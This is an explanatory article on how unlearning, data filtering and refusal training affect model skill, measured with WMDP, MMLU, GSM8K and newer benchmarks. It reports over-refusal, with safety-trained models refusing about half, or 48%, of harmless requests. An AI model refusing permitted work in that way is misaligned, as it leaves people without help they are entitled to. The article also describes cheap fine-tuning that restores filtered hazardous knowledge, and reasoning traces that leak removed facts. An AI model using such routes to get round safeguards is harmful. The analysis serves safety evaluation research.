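The filtering was very selective, leaving the models with 36% of the usual benefit of larger size on viral proteins and practically all of it on other proteins. But the effect was uneven across viral families. In the largest model, the team could be confident of a loss only for retroviruses, so the pooled score could falsely reassure a developer worried about another family. The team trained only one model for each size and filter, and says its measures are proxies that don't show how much harm anyone could do.

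Further training on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost performance. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". O'Brien and colleagues describe their models' resistance as state-of-the-art, but the further training cost a similar amount in both studies, at about $50 for the language model and up to $79 for the largest protein model. Filtering withstands more fine-tuning than unlearning does, but not much compared with the amount a determined person could afford.

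Training on permitted data restored some of the lost ability. When the team trained the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The missing data still mattered, because the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead.

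### A hacking test after the hacking material is gone

Skills that carry over in this way are a bigger problem in cybersecurity, where the permitted material includes most of what programmers write. The Chinese company Moonshot AI faced this problem when it prepared Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026. The company removed security-related material from two later stages of training and kept the general programming tasks.

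Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, which is unrelated to WMDP. The tasks involve recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has to produce a working attack within three attempts. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

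K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 points over K3 with the security material, and it gained 47.7 without it. Moonshot had traced the growth in hacking ability to the security material in those two stages, but removing it prevented only about a sixth of the gain.

The model may have learned most of its hacking skill from ordinary programming, since finding a flaw to exploit it takes much the same understanding as finding it to fix it. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work best on precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training text. By contrast, a model can learn to follow what a program does from an enormous number of harmless documents. In its account of GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to dangerous abilities, Anthropic also warns that some of these abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

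But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, meaning that the company trained an existing model further instead of starting from scratch. K3.1 Pro therefore kept whatever hacking knowledge K3 had. Better programming skills may have let it use that knowledge, and some security material may also have slipped into the later training. The 81% is an upper limit on what the model could have inferred from general ability, and the true figure could be much lower. Finding it would require training a model of nearly three trillion parameters from scratch, with the security material left out of every stage.

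The test is also open-book. The model is given the source code and a hint, so it needs fewer stored facts than it would for a WMDP question, and removing facts from training should lower its score less. The scale may also make the effect look smaller than it is. The fall from 90.5% to 81.0% means that the share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The gap between the two versions might be larger on harder tasks.

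## How does GSM8K reveal damage to general skill?

Removing hazardous knowledge from a model, or training it to refuse dangerous requests, can also damage other skills. Researchers who use WMDP often check for this damage with MMLU alone, as Pan and Wang did when they pooled all 57 subjects into one score. Each GSM8K problem requires several correct steps in a row, so GSM8K can reveal a loss of reliability too small to change many of the single-letter answers on MMLU.

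### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a problem has *n* steps, then:

chance of solving the problem = *p*ⁿ

The table shows what happens when reliability per step falls from 99% to 97%, on problems of up to eight steps, the most that GSM8K requires.

| Steps | Solved at 99% per step | Solved at 97% per step | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 2 |
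| 2 | 98% | 94% | 4 |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 9 |
| 8 | 92% | 78% | 14 |

On a four-option question that needed only one step, the same loss of reliability would lower the score by about 1.5 points, because lucky guesses would offset some of the errors.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself, but neither assumption is quite true. Errors tend to cluster, since a model that misreads a problem at the start will probably get several later steps wrong too. Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2021 that solutions that go off course "quickly become unrecoverable", but today's reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, often go back and check their work. This checking can hide a small loss of reliability. If a safety measure stops the models from checking, their scores could fall further than the formula predicts.

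### Why arithmetic makes a good control

*PreUnlearn* (2026) sorts the effects of unlearning into intended loss, damage to the same domain and damage to unrelated domains. For a model that has unlearned hazardous biology, WMDP measures the first, MMLU's college biology questions measure the second, and GSM8K measures the third. GSM8K's math problems don't require knowledge of hazardous biology, so a drop in its score is hard to explain as successful removal of that knowledge.

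A fall in MMLU is more ambiguous than a fall in GSM8K, especially when researchers choose subjects close to the target. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) mainly checks MMLU topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity. This is a good test of how precisely a method removes its target, but it can't show whether the model has also become worse at unrelated tasks.

GSM8K is a better control when a method removes biology knowledge than when it removes cybersecurity knowledge. Many of WMDP's cybersecurity questions require the model to follow a program step by step, a skill close to the one GSM8K tests. A method that removed this skill could lower both scores while working as its designers intended.

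The clearest case of general damage involves no hazardous knowledge. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) reports GSM8K scores for models that had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors, a change that should not affect arithmetic. After reverse training, the model had lost almost all its ability to solve the problems, even with a correction from the retain set.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives a likely reason for this damage, which is that most words in a forget text are unrelated to the knowledge researchers want to remove. Reverse training on "The mill in Marrowby burned down in 1911" makes the model less likely to produce the date, but also less likely to produce "the", "in" and "down", which it needs for other writing.

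In the same GSM8K comparison, RMU scored 47.1%, NPO 44.1% and the paper's own method, TRU, 42.3%. RMU scored highest, but its forgetting scores show that it failed to remove the model's knowledge of the authors.

### Reading the wrong answers

A GSM8K score can fall for several reasons, only some of which involve arithmetic. Here are four invented replies to the earlier library problem, whose answer is 123.

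| Reply | What went wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| "144 ÷ 4 = 34, so 144 − 34 + 15 = 125" | A calculation error | Follow the working to the first mistake |
| "One hundred and twenty-three books" | The program found no number | Mark the reply by hand |
| "I should not answer this question" | A refusal | Count refusals separately |
| Correct working that stops at "so 21 are still" | The reply reached its length limit | Raise the limit and run it again |

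A researcher can read a random sample of failures from before and after the safety measure and sort them this way. If the measure added 100 failures and 70 of them are refusals, the model may calculate about as well as before. Users would still be worse off, but the remedy would be different.

A longer limit won't help a model that is stuck in a loop. Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, show an unlearned model that repeats fragments of text, never writes the marker that ends its thinking, and so never answers. Other outputs are incoherent from the start. In examples from *Leak@k* (2025), a model that had unlearned WMDP material with NPO sometimes replaced sensitive words with rows of symbols and sometimes wrote gibberish.

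### Unlearning in reasoning models

GSM8K has become too easy for many strong reasoning models, so researchers often test them on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems. Like GSM8K, MATH-500 has the advantage of requiring many correct steps.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) used GSM8K alongside WMDP and MMLU in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*. They began with a problem that affects only models that write out their reasoning. After RMU, such a model could answer a WMDP question wrongly while its reasoning still contained relevant facts or pointed to the right option. The team had another model, o3-mini, judge whether the reasoning leaked such information.

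To stop the leaks, they extended RMU into R²MU, which prompts the model to think about pieces of the forget text, then disrupts its activations on both the text and those thoughts. Another term in the training loss keeps the activations on worked mathematics solutions close to their original values. The team also tested a version without this term.

The table gives their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in per cent. GPQA Diamond is a four-option test of graduate-level science.

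| Version | WMDP answers | Reasoning that leaks | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.7 | 86.5 | 93.8 | 50.0 | 73.4 |
| RMU | 30.6 | 31.2 | 72.9 | 40.5 | 68.2 |
| R²MU without protection | 31.0 | 0.8 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 68.2 |
| R²MU | 30.7 | 0.0 | 91.0 | 48.0 | 68.4 |

The three unlearned models score within a quarter of a point of one another on MMLU, yet one solves about a quarter of the MATH-500 problems and another solves nine in ten. A team that had checked only WMDP and MMLU could easily have chosen the model that failed most of the math problems, because it leaked less than RMU and seemed to have lost no more general skill.

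The unprotected version scored 17.7% on GPQA, which is below chance, so many of its replies probably contained no usable answer. The unprotected version of the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored zero on GPQA and MATH-500, but still 45.6% on MMLU. A model that had only forgotten its science would still get some of GPQA's four-option questions right by luck, so this one had most likely stopped finishing its reasoning.

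MMLU scores can also fall while math scores hold steady. When Wang and colleagues applied RMU to the 8B model, its MATH-500 score went from 86.0% to 86.4%, but its MMLU score dropped from 53.0% to 46.0%. Some of that drop may be intended, because MMLU includes biology questions.

R²MU's good result on MATH-500, a mathematics test, may reflect only the skill that the researchers took care to protect, because the text they used to protect the model's reasoning consisted of mathematics solutions. A control test should differ from both the retain set and the forget set. GPQA covers science, and the model's score on it fell by only two points, which partly addresses this concern.

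Maccoby and Wang dispute the method's success on other grounds. When they applied R²MU to TOFU's invented authors, the model's reasoning collapsed on 95% to 100% of questions about the authors it was supposed to forget. This doesn't contradict the mathematics scores, because a model can break down on one subject and work normally on another. But it does make the absence of leaks less impressive, because Wang and colleagues counted irrelevant reasoning as a success, which would include a loop of meaningless text.

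*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) conflicts with their result more directly. It found that R²MU severely damaged general reasoning in models that handle images as well as text, with some replies repeating "wait" over and over. A method that protects reasoning in one kind of model may not do so in another.

### Training models to refuse

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests without trying to remove what it knows, but it can still greatly reduce the model's skill. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave this loss its name after they trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies. They used two datasets: DirectRefusal, which has a short, fixed piece of thinking before each refusal, and SafeChain, which has long reasoning before each reply.

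In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the DirectRefusal training on a smaller model, s1.1-7B, and measured its GSM8K score. They suspected that the damage came from making a model imitate another writer's style, so they had s1.1-7B restate the safety examples in its own words and trained it on the restated examples.

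In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for recognising harmful requests, and added mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers to the training.

| Model and test | Training | Mathematics score | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, MATH-500 | None | 91.6% | 60.4% of replies harmful |
| | DirectRefusal | 48.8% | 0.8% harmful |
| | SafeChain | 87.4% | 30.8% harmful |
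| s1.1-7B, GSM8K | None | 81.0% | 38.3% of replies safe |
| | DirectRefusal | 26.6% | 99.5% safe |
| | DirectRefusal, reworded | 71.1% | 96.3% safe |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | None | 92.8% | Average safety score 44.0 |
| | SAVeR² | 93.1% | Average safety score 92.8 |

DirectRefusal left s1.1-32B worse at mathematics than the ordinary Qwen model it was built from, which scored 65.2%. s1.1-32B lost more on this test than it had gained from its reasoning training.

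After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B's GSM8K score fell from 81.0% to 26.6%, but this doesn't prove that the model lost its ability to do arithmetic. Xie and colleagues found that models trained on DirectRefusal relied heavily on stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question". On a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the DirectRefusal model refused about half the time, while the original model never refused. Some of its GSM8K failures may therefore be refusals. Others may occur because every example in the dataset trains the model to think briefly.

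A third dataset, R1-ACT, gives stronger evidence that some models had stopped giving usable answers. After training on it, s1.1-7B scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Random guessing would score about 10%. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for thinking and answer together, so some replies may have been cut off. Formatting is a less likely cause, because they used a language model to help mark the answers.

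Rewording the examples recovered most of the lost GSM8K score but reduced safety by about three points. On s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal lowered the GSM8K score from 94.1% to 58.1%, while the reworded version lowered it only to 88.3%.

Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to examples that better match the model's own way of writing. Their evidence is partly circular, because they measured the match by comparing each trained model's answers to mathematics problems with the original model's answers. A model that replies with stock refusals will therefore score poorly on both the match and accuracy. Rewording the examples may also have helped by making the thinking in them longer. It raised average reasoning accuracy by 30 points with DirectRefusal, which has short thinking, and by only 3 points with STAR-1, which already contains careful reasoning.

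### Does safety have to cost skill?

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general skill, saying that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". It adds that methods for reducing the loss still leave a slight one. Huang and colleagues also concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* gives a reason to expect some loss from unlearning too. A model's knowledge is spread across parameters that also serve other purposes, so a change that removes one thing is likely to disturb another.

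But if each gain in safety required a fixed loss of skill, the losses should not vary as much as they do in these experiments. Xie and colleagues made s1.1-7B almost equally safe with the original and the reworded examples, but its GSM8K scores differed by 44 points. When Huang's group trained LIMO32B on SafeChain, the model lost skill without becoming safer. Its GPQA score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, and its share of harmful replies rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

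Training on the same dataset can also do very different amounts of damage. In Xie's experiment, STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's score on MATH-500 from 81.4% to 54.3%. When Sun and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on it, the score fell only from 92.8% to 90.4%. The two experiments used different models, training settings and tests, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

Restricting how much training can change a model may avoid most of the loss. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains only a small correction to them. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters holds 16 million numbers, but the simplest correction is the product of one column and one row, which together hold only 8,000. Training this correction taught refusal about as well as full training did, while reasoning in mathematics, science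 and coding stayed close to its original level.

Xie and colleagues got mixed results from a similar technique. Training s1.1-7B on reworded examples raised its safety score to 98.7% and its GSM8K score slightly, to 82.9%. Training it on the original examples left GSM8K at 81.0% and safety at 38.3%, which suggests that the training had hardly any effect.

Sun and colleagues instead correct each training step. Let *s* be the direction of change that safety training calls for, and *r* the direction that reasoning training calls for. If the two conflict, the method removes the part of *s* that points against *r*:

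corrected *s* = *s* − (min(0, *s*·*r*) / ‖*r*‖²) × *r*

Suppose *r* is (1, 0) and *s* is (−3, 4). Their dot product *s*·*r* is −3, so the corrected step is (−3, 4) + 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). The correction removes the backward movement and keeps the rest of the safety step. Sun and colleagues prove that the correction prevents conflict only to a first approximation, which is accurate for small steps.

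The correction mattered less than the mathematics suggests. Without it, the model scored 90.6% on MATH-500 instead of 93.1%, and leaving out the mathematics and coding problems had the same effect. Both losses were much smaller than the collapse that DirectRefusal caused, so most of the difference between these studies must come from something else.

Other work also found that the method matters. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared three kinds of safety training. One reduced successful attacks but consistently weakened reasoning, while the paper's own method, PreSafe, made the model much safer and largely preserved its reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a favourable balance between safety and reasoning when a model generates its own safety examples, which fits Xie's findings on rewording.

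Comparisons between finished models support the same conclusion, but more weakly. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, so a model can evidently be both safe and strong at reasoning. But companies train their models with different data and budgets, so the comparison can't show how much skill any one model lost through safety training.

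The choice of method matters for unlearning too. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe reverse training as notoriously unstable and say that NPO slows the collapse. Yet in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), reverse training, NPO and RMU all lowered WMDP biology and MMLU scores to about chance, although Li and colleagues had found that RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by only one point. The paper's own method lowered WMDP biology from 63.6% to 27.3% and MMLU only from 57.7% to 56.5%. A large loss in a single run is therefore weak evidence of how much general skill a model must lose in unlearning.

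The evidence rules out a large, unavoidable loss of mathematical skill from safety training, though it does not establish that such training has no drawbacks. SAVeR² kept its model's mathematics score intact, but the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. In Sun and colleagues' tests, SAVeR² also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from about 5% to 48%. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered that share to 22%.

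## What damage can stable GSM8K and MMLU scores miss?

MMLU's average over 57 subjects hardly changes when the score in one subject falls sharply. When Li and colleagues applied CUT, their first unlearning method, to Zephyr-7B, the model's virology score fell by 29.5 points. If every subject counts equally, that lowers the average by 29.5 ÷ 57, or about half a point.

### Losses in neighbouring subjects

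The table gives Li and colleagues' scores, in per cent, before and after CUT.

| MMLU questions | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| All 57 subjects | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |

Yi-34B lost 8% of its above-chance score on MMLU overall, but 64% in computer security and 36% in college computer science. Zephyr-7B lost only three points in college computer science, so a team that tuned the method on this smaller model would have had little warning of the damage to Yi-34B.

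Zephyr-7B may have lost almost everything the virology questions can measure. GPT-4 scored 93.9% in college biology but only 58.2% in virology, hardly better than Yi-34B before unlearning. Introductory virology shouldn't be that much harder than college biology, so some of the virology questions probably have faulty answers. If those faults keep anyone from scoring much above 60%, Zephyr-7B started near the maximum.

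Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when they made Zephyr-7B unlearn harmless subjects. For each subject, they also tested a closely related one that the model was supposed to keep.

| Unlearned subject | Its score | Neighbour to keep | Neighbour's score | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 | 58.6 → 56.6 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 | 58.6 → 56.1 |
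| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 | 58.6 → 50.8 |

Unlearning physics and unlearning economics lowered the overall MMLU score by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.5 points. But mathematics lost 11% of its above-chance score, while econometrics lost 43%. Jurisprudence lost 84%, nearly as much as if it had been a target. The overall average is a poor measure of this damage, partly because it also includes losses in the subjects that the researchers meant to remove.

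How much of this counts as damage is debatable. Perhaps no method could remove a model's knowledge of law without harming its knowledge of jurisprudence. The same doubt applies to virology. Li and colleagues treat the virology questions as introductory material that the model should have kept, and conclude that their method removes too much. O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered hazardous biology out of training data, instead left virology out of their tests of general knowledge because it overlaps too much with WMDP.

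O'Brien and colleagues split MMLU into two tests. One covers 53 subjects, leaving out virology, medical genetics, and high-school and college biology, so it mostly measures knowledge that has little to do with what the filter should have removed. The other covers only high-school and college biology, which is harmless but close to the hazardous material. If only the second score fell, the filter would have removed too much biology without doing wider harm. In the full MMLU score, dozens of other subjects would dilute that fall.

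The split is a clear improvement on a single average, but neither test includes virology or medical genetics. A filter could remove everything a nurse might want to know about viruses and still pass both. Biologists could mark each virology question as harmless or not before the experiment, rather than accepting or rejecting whole subjects. Researchers could then report accuracy on the harmless questions as a third score.

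Tests of unlearning should include harmless questions close to the hazard, because an imprecise method is most likely to do damage there. If a model unlearns the invented town of Marrowby, questions about the next town along the valley are more likely to expose an imprecise method than questions about algebra. People also need this nearby knowledge. Li and colleagues note that most cybersecurity knowledge is useful for defence as well as attack, so unlearning it could hurt the people who protect computer systems. They propose giving the public the unlearned model and letting approved professionals use the original, which would require a company to verify its customers' identities and intentions. This would reduce the harm to approved professionals, but a student without approval would still get the damaged model.

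### Memorised problems and changed numbers

GSM8K is far from both biology and law, so it can reveal only general damage. It is also an old public test, and models may have seen its questions during training.

To find out how much this matters, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. People wrote the problems without help from language models, and other people solved each one without seeing the intended answer. The team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed, and matched the new set to GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. When annotators saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Under a time limit, people solved slightly more of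 the new problems than of the old ones. So if a model does worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, the most likely reason is that it had an unfair advantage on GSM8K.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The leading models of 2024 showed little sign of this. Even models with large gaps could do real arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model, dropped 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

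The Mistral family was among the worst affected, and Zephyr-7B, the usual subject of unlearning experiments, is a fine-tuned Mistral model. Memorised answers can make the loss of skill from unlearning look smaller or larger than it is. A model whose arithmetic has weakened may still recite memorised answers, which hides part of the loss. The score can also fall without any loss of skill if unlearning disrupts those memories but leaves the arithmetic intact. An 8-point gap is too small to hide a collapse, but it is larger than most of the losses researchers call negligible.

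One remedy is to generate fresh problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and made 50 versions of each. The earlier library problem could become one about 7 shelves of 32 records, with the same steps and a different answer. The researchers tested 25 models on the 50 sets of 100 questions.

The gap between a model's best and worst scores across the sets was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' reasoning is fragile, but luck alone could produce such gaps. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each question and took 50 sets of 100 questions, its best score would typically be about 18 points higher than its worst.

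The direction of the change is better evidence. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original 100 questions than the middle of their range on the altered versions. Changing only the names made little difference, while changing the numbers lowered scores more. Memorisation would explain this, since a remembered answer doesn't help once the numbers change. However, all 25 models answered the same 100 original questions, so their results aren't independent.

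Mirzadeh and colleagues got their most striking result by adding an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Many models subtracted those five from the total. Scores fell by up to 65 points, and OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats this experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions with added remarks had not been released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. Scores fell about as much as in the original experiment. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each remark was truly irrelevant, and only 117 of 945 passed. A typical rejected remark was that an item had cost a different amount last month, which made it unclear which price to use. On the 117 questions that passed, the models lost between 0 and 2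 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero.

GPT-4o's large drop disappeared too, even though the model was the same version that was current in 2024. So the better result came mainly from removing ambiguous questions, not from progress in the models. With only 117 questions, the replication can't rule out a real loss of a few points, but it shows that a careless variant of GSM8K can make an undamaged model look damaged. A team that writes its own variants to look for damage could easily make the same mistake.

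### Faulty questions and full marks

The original GSM8K contains faulty questions as well. Its creators estimated that 1.7% of problems had serious errors or ambiguities, but later checks found a much higher share. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave 300 GSM8K questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 and corrected the answer to another, so 9% had some fault. In one, ten cattle stalls become twenty halfway through the problem. In Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, human annotators judged 88 of 997 GSM8K questions invalid, a similar share.

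The true share of faulty questions could be higher, because Vendrow and colleagues did not inspect questions on which every model agreed with the official answer. Leading models scored about 95% at the time, so they made fewer errors than there were faulty questions. They must have given the official answer to some questions that have no clear answer, perhaps by reading the question as its author did or by recalling the answer.

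Vendrow and colleagues cleaned parts of 15 benchmarks, including GSM8K, until a perfect score was possible, and called the results platinum benchmarks. On most of them, no model got everything right. So some of the last 5% of errors, which many people had blamed on bad questions, were real mistakes. In an unlearning experiment, faulty questions can also make a model appear to lose skill when it hasn't. For example, it may lose a mark because it reads an ambiguous question differently after unlearning.

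GSM8K is also saturated, meaning that it has become too easy for strong models. Top scores had passed 95% by mid-2024, and by January 2025 some companies had stopped reporting GSM8K scores when they announced new models. A saturated test can still detect a large loss of skill, but a small loss shows up mainly on questions that a model can only just solve, and GSM8K has few of those left for leading models. A model could lose much of its ability in university mathematics and still solve GSM8K's grade-school word problems.

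A stable GSM8K score is better evidence of undamaged skill in the smaller models used in unlearning research than in leading models. Xie and colleagues trained one such model, the reasoning model s1.1-7B, to refuse harmful requests. It started at 81.0% on GSM8K, so many of the questions were presumably difficult for it, and mild damage could make it miss some that it had answered correctly. A company that wants to know whether a safety measure has harmed its strongest model needs harder problems, or a stricter way of scoring easy ones.

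### Right once or right every time

Researchers usually give a model one try at each GSM8K question, often with settings that make it always choose the most probable next token. A model that would fail one time in six at normal settings can then get the same score as one that never fails.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of unreliability in 18 models. The benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or rearranging letters by a simple rule. The questions come in 136 groups, each with an original and three variants that change the details but need the same skill. Four people tried each original, and the team kept it only if at least three got it right.

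Every model answered each question six times. From these replies, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often four tries at the same question would all be right:

consistency = ways to choose 4 of the right replies / ways to choose 4 of all 6 replies

There are 15 ways to choose four replies from six. If one of the six is wrong, only 5 of those choices contain four correct replies, so consistency is 5/15, or 33%. For each group of four questions, the team multiplied the four consistency scores, which gives the chance that 16 replies, four to each question, are all correct.

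Suppose a model gives 24 replies to one group and only one is wrong. Its single-try score is 23/24, or 96%. Its group score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%.

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 replies had to be right. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all 16 replies had to be right.

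Some of this widening is arithmetic, because any strict enough rule turns small error rates into large ones. If the five best models had made their errors at random, they would have given 16 correct replies in a row only about 60% of the time. They did much better because their errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it sometimes did. Asking each question once can reveal the first kind of failure, given enough questions, but identifying the second requires asking each question repeatedly.

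The benchmark overstates how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. Errors in perceiving images also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and GSM8K has no images. On the mathematical and rule-following questions, GPT-6.2 Astra had a group score of 98.3%. Leading models have very little trouble with elementary arithmetic, even under the strict rule.

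Kelly and colleagues did not test unlearning, but two of their results are directly relevant to safety measures, one of which concerns refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time on these harmless questions, which would lower its score on a single-try test by at most 1.6 points. But its group score was 63.0%, and would have been 67.4% if the refusals had counted as correct.

The other concerns how long a model thinks before it answers. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the effort setting of Gemini 4 Carbon, its average thinking length fell from 6,616 tokens to 29.

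| Gemini 4 Carbon | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 95.6% | 90.9% |
| Right at least once in 16 tries | 100% | 100% |
| Right on all 16 tries | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| Right on all 16, mathematical and rule-following questions only | 97.5% | 55.1% |

With less thinking, the model could still solve at least one question in every group, but it became much less reliable. Safety training that teaches a model to think only briefly before replying, as the DirectRefusal examples do, might cause a similar loss of reliability. A single-try score on a test of easy questions would show only part of that loss.

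The same scoring would work on GSM8K. Suppose a model solves every problem on all six tries before unlearning, and afterwards fails one of six tries on a tenth of the problems. Its single-try score falls by 1.7 points, which a researcher might dismiss, but the share of problems it would solve four times out of four falls by 6.7 points.

### How large a loss could the test have missed?

A fall of 1.7 points is easy to dismiss because luck alone can produce it. GSM8K's 1,319 test questions are a sample of all the problems that someone could write in the same style, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin is:

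margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 80% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points either way. For the difference between two such scores, the margin grows to about 3.1 points if a researcher has only the two percentages. Xie and colleagues report that a method raised s1.1-7B's GSM8K score from 81.0% to 82.9%, but a gain of 1.9 points could be due to chance.

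Researchers can do better by comparing the two versions of the model question by question. Both versions answer the same problems, so an easy set helps both and a hard set hurts both, and only the answers that change carry information about the safety measure. Suppose that after unlearning, 58 answers go from right to wrong and 42 go from wrong to right. The net loss is 16 answers out of 1,319, or 1.2 points. The margin is:

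margin = 1.96 × √(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / *n*) / *n*

With these numbers, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(58 + 42 − 16²/1,319) / 1,319, or about 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the score is therefore −2.7 to +0.3 points.

That range includes both zero and a loss of 2.5 points, so the experiment does not show whether the model lost skill. Many papers would still report that the method preserved mathematical skill, because the fall is not statistically significant.

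Small tests can also miss damage when researchers treat "no significant fall" as "no damage". MMLU's smallest subjects have 100 questions each. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's computer security score from 63% to 50%, but on a test of that size, the margin of error for this fall is nearly 14 points if a researcher has only the two scores. A model could therefore lose a third of its above-chance score in a subject without a significant fall. The neighbouring subjects, where damage is most likely, are often the ones MMLU measures least precisely.

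A better rule is to decide before the experiment how large a loss would be acceptable, and to say that skill is preserved only if no loss in the range exceeds that limit. With a limit of 2 points, the model in the example fails because it may have lost 2.7, but with a limit of 3 points it passes. A researcher who sets the limit after seeing the result can simply choose 3. The limit should depend on what people will use the model for. One extra mistake in 50 problems may be tolerable in a homework helper but unacceptable in a program that checks medicine doses.

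A strict tolerance requires a large test. In the example, about 7.6% of the answers changed, and at that rate a margin of 1 point would take roughly 2,900 questions, more than twice as many as the GSM8K test contains. Templates like those of Mirzadeh and colleagues can supply more questions, but ten versions of one problem provide less information than ten different problems, because a model that gets one version wrong will probably get the others wrong too. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* accounts for this by calculating its margins from the 100 templates instead of treating its 1,000 questions as independent.

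If a researcher checks all 57 MMLU subjects for significant changes at the usual 95% level, about three will show one by chance even if the model is unharmed. Researchers can avoid false alarms over subjects like astronomy, and avoid leaving out a drop in virology, by naming in advance the subjects closest to the hazardous knowledge and the largest acceptable drop in each.

These margins account only for the choice of questions. Repeating the unlearning on the same model with a different random start can also change the result, and Yang and colleagues saw MMLU scores vary by about 2.5 points between repeated runs. A narrow margin on one trained model is therefore weak evidence of how the method will do on the next run.

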